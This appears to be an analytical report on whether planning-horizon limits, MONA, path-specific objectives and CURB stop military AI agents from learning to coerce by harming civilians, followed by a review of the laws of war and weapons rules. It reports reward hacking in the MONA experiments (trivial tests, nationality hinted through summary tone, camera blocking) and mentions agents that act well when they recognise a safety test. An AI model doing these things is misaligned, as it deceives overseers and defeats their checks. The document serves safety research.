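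A low discount factor shrinks late rewards without removing them. In the original shelling example, where a concession worth 100 arrives after fifty steps, an agent with γ = 0.9 holds fire. If the concession were worth about 3,900, the same agent would shell the village. Short episodes remove late rewards entirely. If every training episode ends after twenty steps and the simulated war then starts afresh, the concession never arrives, so the agent can't learn to pursue it, however large it is.

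Some experiments suggest that a low discount factor discourages learned aggression. Short-sighted agents learned less aggressive policies in Leibo and colleagues' apple-gathering game, and Calvano and colleagues' pricing algorithms colluded much less at γ = 0.35 than at 0.95.

However, an agent with γ = 0 can still learn to use civilians as shields, because the reward is immediate. *MONA* points out that an agent can also carry out a scheme longer than its horizon if the early steps happen to be rewarded anyway. For example, the earlier agent that started shelling a village while aiming at convoys could finish a long campaign that it would never have begun on purpose.

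A fixed end point can even make an agent more violent, as may have happened with GPT-5.2 in Payne's nuclear games.

### Moving the foresight to an overseer

An agent that ignores the future is of little use for most tasks. Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, or MONA, is a Google DeepMind method that tries to keep such an agent useful by having an overseer look ahead for it. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest value of

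r + γ · V(next),

where V(next) is the value of the situation that follows. MONA drops that term and favours the action with the highest value of

r_I + r_A,

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval. For the village agent, one step of training would go like this:

1. The agent chooses an action, such as shelling the village.
2. The environment returns the immediate reward, which is −5.
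3. The overseer estimates how much the action will help later on and turns the estimate into a score, without waiting to see what happens.
4. The learning algorithm treats this one step as a complete episode and makes the action more likely if the two numbers add up to more than the alternatives offer.

*MONA* reports three experiments on reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers did not want. In one, a language model wrote ten tests for a program, then wrote the program and earned reward if the program passed them. After about 500 training steps, the model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. Given a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but did better on tests the researchers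 had held back.

In another experiment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only its summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances did so 70% of the time. With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. The ordinary model scored higher by hinting at nationality through the tone of its summaries. The MONA model scored about 0.4.

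In the remaining experiment, an agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in, but the agent could block the camera and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) took the results in the first two rows of the table from DeepMind's released data and added its own test.

| Agent | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
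|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with Heath's best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The perfect overseer had access to the value of every move to an agent that did the task properly. Heath replaced it with two models trained to predict intended and unintended behaviour. His agent never hacked the reward, but it seldom finished the task. He trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so it may not have trained long enough to learn either behaviour.

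MONA's effect on the village agent would depend on what the overseer thought of coercion. If the overseer sees no benefit in shelling the village, the approval is 0 and the agent holds fire. If the overseer expects an average gain of 25 from the concession and sets the approval to match, the total is 20 and the agent learns to shell. MONA protects best against strategies the overseer wouldn't understand, but frightening a government by shelling a village is easy to understand. *MONA* includes a proof that a myopic agent behaves like the best possible far-sighted one if the approval perfectly reflects future rewards.

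An army might calculate approval by running each action through a wargame, but this could bring coercion back even if no officer had thought of it. In a variant of the loan experiment, approval for a summary depended on the decision a frozen model made after reading it. The agent learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen model took nationality into account.

The designer also has to decide what counts as one step. If "besiege the village" is a single action that lasts a month, the concession can arrive within the step and count as immediate reward. *MONA* recommends making steps too small for an agent to do unacceptable damage in any one of them, but this is hard when a single step can be an artillery strike.

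### How foresight returns

Training can produce far-sighted behaviour even when an agent's discount factor, γ, is zero. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a game in which cooperating lowers an agent's reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 in the next round. An agent with γ = 0 should never cooperate, and ordinary policy-gradient learners behaved as expected. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many learners now cooperated, because those that did so collected more reward and were copied. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made cooperation more common.

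Coercion also involves a loss now and a gain later. Suppose a developer trains fifty agents at γ = 0 and keeps those that win the most campaigns. If a few shell villages by chance and this wins concessions, the developer will keep those agents. Picking the best of several training runs by hand could have the same effect, since the person choosing looks at the result of the whole war.

Some learners failed even without such selection. Krueger and colleagues ran five simple Q-learners with γ at 0, and three kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. The learners usually repeated their last action, so the reward for cooperating in one round tended to arrive while they were cooperating again, and they credited it to the later round. An agent that shells a village every day could similarly credit today's shelling with a concession that last month's shelling produced.

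To counter this, Krueger and colleagues rotated learners through separate copies of the environment, so that another learner collected the benefit of each investment. This almost eliminated the problem in their simplest tests, but it did not work well in a simulated news recommender. It also requires many copies of the war, so developers could use it in a simulator but not with an agent that keeps learning in the field.

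Reward shaping and RUDDER's redistributed rewards can restore foresight too, since both let an agent pursue a distant concession while maximising only immediate reward.

Language models are even harder to make short-sighted, because they are trained on text about long campaigns before reinforcement learning begins. *MONA* acknowledges that its method only stops reinforcement learning from rewarding multi-step schemes. A model may still pursue such a scheme because of a character it acquired elsewhere in training.

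### Keeping the agent ignorant of its adversary

A designer could withhold all reports on the enemy's morale and politics. The agent would then find it harder to tell which governments frighten easily, but as the earlier arithmetic showed, an agent that can't tell these governments from others may shell every village instead of a few. It would still see roads become free after it shelled villages, and M-FOS and plain Q-learners both learned to influence opponents from this kind of experience. The designer could also hide the concessions, but then the agent would not know when to stop shelling.

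An agent without an adversary model would have serious trouble recognising surrender. Suppose it gets a reward of 10 for destroying an enemy unit and loses reward whenever the unit shoots back. Attacking soldiers who have laid down their weapons would then lose it the least reward, because they don't shoot back. The agent would also have trouble foreseeing escalation. It could learn that a certain kind of strike led to retaliation in training, but it would have no way to work out how a new enemy might react to losing power in its capital.

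Training against fixed opponents is another kind of limit, and its effect depends on how those opponents behave. If a simulated government never reacts to civilian suffering, the agent learns that shelling villages gains it nothing. If the government reacts in a fixed way, it is easy to exploit. Weis and colleagues produced their first extortioner by training it against a frozen agent, and Cannon and Goericke's agents learned to exploit a scripted enemy's rule for retreating. An agent trained against an unresponsive government might still learn to coerce if it kept learning in a war against a responsive one.

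These limits do not remove what a language model already knows. Even without reports on the enemy's morale, it can infer from its general knowledge that ministers fear for their cities. A developer could filter accounts of sieges and bombing campaigns out of the training text, but that would also remove much of the evidence that such campaigns fail.

### Cutting the path from suffering to concession

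A designer can change what an agent is rewarded for instead of limiting what it foresees or knows. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) shows how to remove an agent's incentive to gain reward by influencing a chosen variable. The variable should be one that an agent could easily manipulate and that is hard to specify a good reward for. A path-specific objective scores each action by the total reward the agent could expect if that variable had the value it would have had under a default action. The earlier test for an instrumental control incentive makes the same substitution, but here the agent trains on the resulting score.

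In one example, an agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching an ice cream by a short path but only 1 by a long path, because the ice cream melts on the way. A person is blocking the short path, and an ordinary agent pushes him into a river to get past. An agent with a path-specific objective scores the short path as if the person were still blocking it, so it takes the long path. If he falls in by accident, it takes the short path.

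As before, the government gives up a road worth 10 with probability 0.6 if the village suffers and 0.1 if it does not. Suppose shelling the village subtracts 1 from the village agent's payoff. Destroying the government's guns would also subtract 1, but it would raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.4 without hurting any civilians. The agent's default action is to hold fire.

| Action | Ordinary score | Score with the village's suffering held at its default | Score with the government's decision held at its default |
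|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shell the village | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Destroy the guns | 3 | 3 | 0 |

If the agent plans as if the village's suffering were fixed, its best choice is to destroy the guns. Planning as if the government's decision were fixed also stops the shelling, but it leaves the agent no reason to seek any concession, even by offering good terms.

The substitution can also cancel a penalty for civilian harm. If the designer subtracts 4 whenever the village suffers, an agent deciding whether to hit a nearby convoy will score the strike as if the village were unhurt and ignore the penalty. The general definition lets the designer avoid this by cutting only the arrow in the causal diagram from the village's suffering to the government's decision, and keeping the arrow from the suffering to the penalty.

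The method covers only the variables that the designer has marked. If these include deaths and injuries but not fear, an agent could still frighten people with night-time flights over their homes. The agent would also still benefit from burning crops to starve enemy fighters, since this does not work by influencing the government's decision.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that removing an agent's incentive to influence something makes the agent safe only if that thing is stable, meaning that actions taken for other purposes are unlikely to damage it. Villages in a war zone aren't stable in this sense. In a version of the news-recommender simulation, path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' tastes, but even random recommendations caused some drift.

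Calculating these scores requires a good model of the adversary, because the designer has to estimate what the government would do if the shells fell but the village were unhurt. For effects that last more than one step, experiments alone cannot provide this estimate, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions. A designer who forbade all modelling of the adversary could not use this safeguard.

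### Deaths that come later

A short horizon makes an agent give less weight to delayed civilian deaths as well as to delayed concessions. Suppose an agent gains 3 immediately by destroying a water plant that serves both a garrison and a town. Fifty steps later, people begin to die of disease, for which the designer has set a penalty of 200. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the penalty keeps about 0.5% of its weight, or about 1. This is less than the gain of 3, so the agent destroys the plant.

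The agent would spare the plant if γ were above about 0.919. In the original example, slow coercion becomes worthwhile only above 0.968, so a γ of 0.94 would protect both the plant and the village. But this depends on when the deaths occur. If they came after 150 steps, the agent would need γ above 0.972 to spare the plant, and no value of γ would prevent both harms. Short episodes have the same problem if they end before people fall ill. Under MONA, the deaths count only if the overseer thinks of them and lowers its approval.

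### Penalties and limits on harm

A designer could discount the agent's gains in the usual way and give civilian deaths their full weight however late they come:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … − w · (h₀ + h₁ + h₂ + …),

where h is the civilian harm at each step and w is the penalty per unit of harm. With this objective, an agent with γ = 0.9 would subtract the full 200 for the water plant and spare it, yet would still have little interest in a slow concession.

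To prevent an attack, the penalty has to exceed the full, undiscounted gain. Suppose an attack brings a gain of 10 and a penalty of 5. Ten steps ahead, the gain is worth only about 3.5 to the agent, less than the penalty, so it plans to hold back. When the opportunity arrives, the gain is worth 10 again and the agent attacks.

Training becomes easier if the designer forecasts the deaths and subtracts the whole penalty at the moment of the attack. MONA's approval could supply this penalty if the overseer scored only harm to civilians and gave no credit for concessions. The forecaster would have to understand water systems and disease, but would need to understand enemy politics only to predict deaths from retaliation. For slow coercion, combining a short horizon for gains with a long one for harm looks more promising than using a short horizon for both.

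However large the penalty for killing civilians, an agent will still kill them if the concession it expects is valuable enough. A hard constraint instead sets a limit that no reward can justify exceeding, for example by requiring the agent to keep expected civilian deaths below 2 per campaign. But within that limit, the agent will cause deaths wherever they bring the most reward. If it gains 3 per death from shelling convoys near houses and 25 per death from shelling a village to frighten the government, all the deaths it causes will come from coercion. Because the limit applies to the average, it also permits a 1% chance of killing 190 people, which amounts to 1.9 expected deaths.

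Designers can forbid particular actions. *MONA* mentions such restrictions as a sensible precaution, but notes that in the real world there are usually many ways to do the same thing. An agent forbidden to shell a village could cut off its water instead. A successful threat kills no one, so a penalty or limit on deaths would not apply to it, and a rule against coercion would have to cover threats as well as attacks.

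### Penalising learned retaliation

One recent proposal targets the threat itself. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, describe a method called CURB for pricing algorithms that punish each other for undercutting. It measures how differently an algorithm behaves after its rival has undercut it. The measure adds up the differences in the probability of each action and halves the total:

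distance = ½ · Σ |P(action after undercutting) − P(action otherwise)|.

During training, CURB subtracts this distance, multiplied by a number λ, from the algorithm's reward. It also gives each algorithm invented experiences in which it undercuts its rival and nothing bad happens, so that it learns not to expect punishment.

The collusion index is 0 when profits are at the competitive level and 1 when they are at the monopoly level. In a market with two firms, it was 0.88 without CURB and 0.003 with λ at 0.2. The penalty alone reduced collusion only partly, and the invented experiences alone made little difference. With three firms, λ had to be 0.5 to bring the index close to zero. CURB also worked when firms set quantities instead of prices, and it substantially reduced collusion between neural networks. Sivachandran and Paleja proved that, with two players and under certain assumptions,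 a strong enough penalty prevents learners from settling on strategies that depend on punishment.

They assume that real punishment sustains the high prices, which Calvano and colleagues argued and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso dispute. The penalty partly worked, which suggests that the algorithms' reactions to each other matter. But it would also disrupt a rule that reacted to every change in price, so its partial success doesn't settle the dispute.

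For the village agent, undercutting would correspond to the government's refusal to give up the road. An agent that shells the village on 90% of days after a refusal and 10% of other days has a distance of 0.8. It could reduce the distance to zero by never shelling the village, or by shelling it every day. Constant shelling would be useless as coercion, because the government could not stop it by giving in, but it would be worse for the villagers. The distance penalty therefore has to be combined with a separate penalty or limit on the harm itself.

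A general penalty on reacting to the government could also discourage the agent from ceasing fire when the government surrenders. Sivachandran and Paleja suggest tailoring the definition of defection so that the penalty applies only to harmful patterns. A designer could also compare only how often the agent shells villages, leaving it free to respond in other ways.

Other parts of CURB would be hard to apply to a war. CURB gives the invented experiences to the player who might otherwise give in. In a war that player would be the enemy government, which no designer can retrain. CURB also uses recent behaviour to estimate the distance. If the government always gave in, there would be no refusals for comparison, so CURB could miss a threat that worked every time.

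### Tests in conflict settings

The experiments on MONA, path-specific objectives and CURB do not involve war or anything resembling attacks on civilians. DeepMind's researchers tested MONA on two language-model agents that bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the agents to take turns winning at low prices. The agents tried this but did not keep it up, and they ended up bidding much as they did under MONA. The experiment therefore did not show whether MONA changes how agents treat each other.

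| Option | Setting of the experiments | Could the agent put pressure on another decision-maker? |
|---|---|---|
| Low discount factor | Apple gathering and pricing | In pricing |
| Deadline | Payne's nuclear crisis games | Yes, but the games with deadlines also used different scenarios |
| MONA | Coding, loans, a grid world and auctions | Only in the auctions |
| Path-specific objectives | The ice-cream example and a news recommender | No |
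| CURB | Price and quantity competition | Yes |

Of the conflict tests described so far, the naval wargame by Leidos and Domino Data Lab comes closest to testing rules about civilian harm. It tests whether an agent can avoid incidental harm to merchant ships, but provides little evidence about coercion.

Researchers could add to the simulated war proposed earlier a water plant whose loss kills people 150 steps later. By testing each safeguard in turn, they would notice if one stopped the shelling of villages but left more people to die from dirty water.

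## Do the laws of war and weapons rules limit foresight or adversary modelling?

The laws of war treat the road agent and the village agent differently. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 51(2) forbids attacks on civilians, as well as acts or threats of violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among them. Military advantage does not justify breaking this rule, so an army breaks the law if its agent shells the village to frighten a government, however valuable the road is.

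The road agent's convoy is a lawful target, but under Article 51(5)(b), the proportionality rule that Maathuis trained learners to apply, the harm to the nearby village must not be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 also requires attackers to take precautions. They must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and call off an attack that turns out to be excessive. An army that relied on an agent with no regard for the village would have trouble meeting these duties, even if the damage happened to be proportionate.

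The Protocol also covers harm that helps the attacker without being coercive. Article 54 forbids starving civilians as a method of warfare and generally protects their food supplies, so an army could not lawfully starve enemy fighters by burning grain they share with farmers.

The ban on terror covers threats, which a penalty on deaths would miss. But its wording may not cover an agent that sends ministers a secret message threatening the village. The agent would be using civilians to coerce the ministers, though its purpose would hardly be to spread terror among villagers who might never hear of the threat.

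The United States has signed the Protocol but not ratified it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers the bans on attacking and terrorising civilians to be customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the Protocol.

### Whose purpose counts when a policy is learned?

The laws of war and weapons rules apply to states and people. If a commander knows that an agent shells villages to win concessions and leaves it running, a court can examine the commander's purpose in the usual way. The case is harder if nobody knew, for example if the designers rewarded the agent only for gaining roads and the commander thought it was firing at convoys.

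Courts already infer purpose from conduct. In 2003 the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted General Stanislav Galić of terrorising civilians during the siege of Sarajevo. The appeal judges held in 2006 that terror must be the principal aim but need not be the only one, and that judges can infer it from the nature, manner, timing and duration of the acts. An agent that shelled a village after every refusal and stopped after every concession would leave similar evidence, but that evidence might show only what training had reinforced, rather than intentions like those the judges inferred in Galić's case.

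The earlier replay test, which shows whether an agent gains from civilian suffering, could serve as a partial proxy for purpose. Researchers could use a further replay to estimate which purpose was primary. Suppose an agent receives an average reward of 12 for attacking a power station. The reward falls to 9 if the residents come to no harm, and to 3 if they suffer but the enemy's radar keeps its electricity. The suffering therefore contributes 3 and the loss of the radar 9, which suggests a mainly military purpose. Lawyers would still have to decide separately whether the station was a military target and whether the harm was excessive.

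The test would miss an agent that bombed a city because it wrongly believed this would force a surrender, even though the city would still have been the object of the attack. The test's result also depends on how the government is simulated, so each side in a trial could present a simulator that supported its case.

The test has a clearer use before deployment, when Article 36 requires states that have joined the Protocol to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Reviewers need to predict what the weapon will do, but they don't have to prove that anyone intended harm. Replays could show them that an agent had learned to use civilian suffering to its advantage.

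### Operating time and planning horizon

Several weapons rules limit how long a weapon operates, rather than how far ahead it plans. In 2021 the ICRC proposed banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the types of target and on the duration, geographical scope and scale of use, partly so that a human could exercise judgement over each attack.

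A commander could obey a one-hour limit on each mission while using an agent trained to win concessions weeks later. Suppose designers train the agent in a simulated war lasting several months, where shelling villages eventually makes the enemy give up roads. They freeze its policy and install it in a gun. During its permitted hour, the agent shells a village because training made that action more likely, even though the gun will be off long before any government responds. If the commander switches it on every morning, fifty one-hour missions could add up to a long coercive campaign.

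The opposite can also happen. An agent with γ = 0 might run for six months and spend all of it sheltering beside houses.

A limit on operating time would cap the agent's planning horizon only if designers also ended each training episode when the weapon had to switch off. Even if they didn't, the limit could protect civilians, because the agent would have less time to do damage and somebody might notice the shelled villages before the next mission. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would rule out autonomous attacks on the villagers, but an agent could still put pressure on them by destroying a water plant.

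### The American directive

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires an autonomous weapon to complete its engagements within a timeframe and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for input. The directive sets no maximum timeframe, so it allows a month-long operation if that is what the commander intends.

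Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive this in urgent cases. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change enough to fall outside the earlier approval. Raising the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.99 could make slow coercion worthwhile, but reviewers would have to recognise that changing this one number was a substantial modification.

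The testing rules are more promising because they require analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour, which could include learned coercion. The directive also aims to minimise "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. This definition would cover an agent that began shelling villages without its commander intending it. It would not cover shelling that the commander wanted, which only the directive's separate requirement to obey the law of war would prohibit.

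The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days of 5 June, followed by annual reviews. That deadline passed on 3 September, but no new version appears to have been published. The memorandum also calls for military AI to be "steerable", which it defines as having internal behaviour that can be shaped to pursue given objectives. A designer could use steerability to shorten or lengthen a system's planning horizon.

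Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that the update should tighten the directive's definitions because people routinely confuse terms like "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". Clearer terms would help settle which systems the directive covers, but would not by themselves restrict how far ahead those systems can plan.

### The treaty talks

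Countries have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A draft by the convention's Group of Governmental Experts, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), calls for limits on the types of targets, the duration and geographical scope of operations, and the number of engagements a weapon can undertake autonomously.

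All four of these limits concern what a weapon does once it is active. The draft's broader aim is that the people responsible for a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects. A lawyer might use that aim to argue against a far-sighted coercive agent, since a government's decision several months later is hard to anticipate. The same argument would do little against shielding, because its effects are immediate and easy to foresee.

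The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the group instead has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

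The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The talks were held under a convention that works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a proposal. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out that existing humanitarian law still applies to these weapons.

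### A ban on capable long-term planners

One proposal does target planning horizon directly. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Science, 2024), Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell proposed that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, meaning algorithms designed to choose plans by how well they serve a goal over a long time horizon. They also proposed strict controls on the resources needed to build such agents.

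They worry that humans could lose control of AI. An agent that maximises reward over a long period has an incentive to stop people from withholding that reward, and a capable one might behave well during a safety test because it recognises the test. They therefore doubt that testing could show such an agent to be safe.

The ban would have large gaps as a safeguard for civilians in war. It applies only to very capable agents, but Q-learners with small tables have learned to punish competitors, and an effective horizon of 32 steps was enough in the original shelling example. It also covers only algorithms designed for long-term planning, but agents can gain foresight that nobody designed, either through selection among trained agents or from text about past wars.

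The ban would also have drawbacks. Long-term planning is useful for much civilian work, so developers would resist a broad definition, and a country that adopted the ban alone might fear falling behind. In war, an agent may need a long horizon to account for deaths that occur months after an attack.

No legislature is known to have enacted the ban. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer than most rules. It lists long-horizon planning among the capabilities developers should consider when they assess systemic risks, but doesn't forbid that capability.

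Whether a ban covered military systems would depend on its exemptions. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and other governments might insist on a similar exception. Without one, a ban on development could affect armies through their suppliers, because NSPM-11 directs American agencies to adopt commercial frontier models. The same memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system they rely on without the government's knowledge and approval. A developer who discovered that its model planned coercive campaigns would therefore need government approval to shorten the model's planning horizon after delivery.

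### Tools that advise but do not fire

The draft treaty rules concern weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. A planning tool that recommends cutting off a city's electricity but leaves the decision to an officer is outside that category.

The American directive has a slightly different scope. It excludes systems that are not weapon systems but covers semi-autonomous weapons, including functions that point out or prioritise targets for an operator. It therefore covers software that ranks targets inside a missile system, though a purely semi-autonomous weapon doesn't need the senior review. The directive probably doesn't cover a campaign planner such as Thunderforge if it only drafts plans. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software that links the steps of an attack as a weapon system in its own right, which could bring more of these tools under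 weapons rules.

Additional Protocol I still applies to the people who use the tools. Article 57 places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so an officer can't escape them by accepting a computer's recommendation. But an officer who approves a power cut to disable a radar, unaware that the tool recommended it because it would frighten residents, would be weighing the wrong military advantage.

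The Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets, which cover some advisory tools, are softer guidance from a 2021 memo rather than a formal instruction. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review in which the Government Accountability Office surveyed ten officials working on ten military AI projects, some of them meant to improve tactical decisions. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten officials are a small sample from more than 300 projects, some of which were at an early stage.

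Congress may add firmer rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill would require staff to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" and commanders to keep ultimate responsibility for the use of force. An officer could meet both requirements and still approve a coercive plan, knowingly or not.

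None of these rules or proposals is known to restrict how a system models an adversary. The Department of Defense directive mentions adversaries mainly to require that weapons work against enemies who adapt and take countermeasures, which gives designers a reason to model them better. The laws of war also require some understanding of the enemy. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, and an agent without an adversary model would struggle to recognise that intention.
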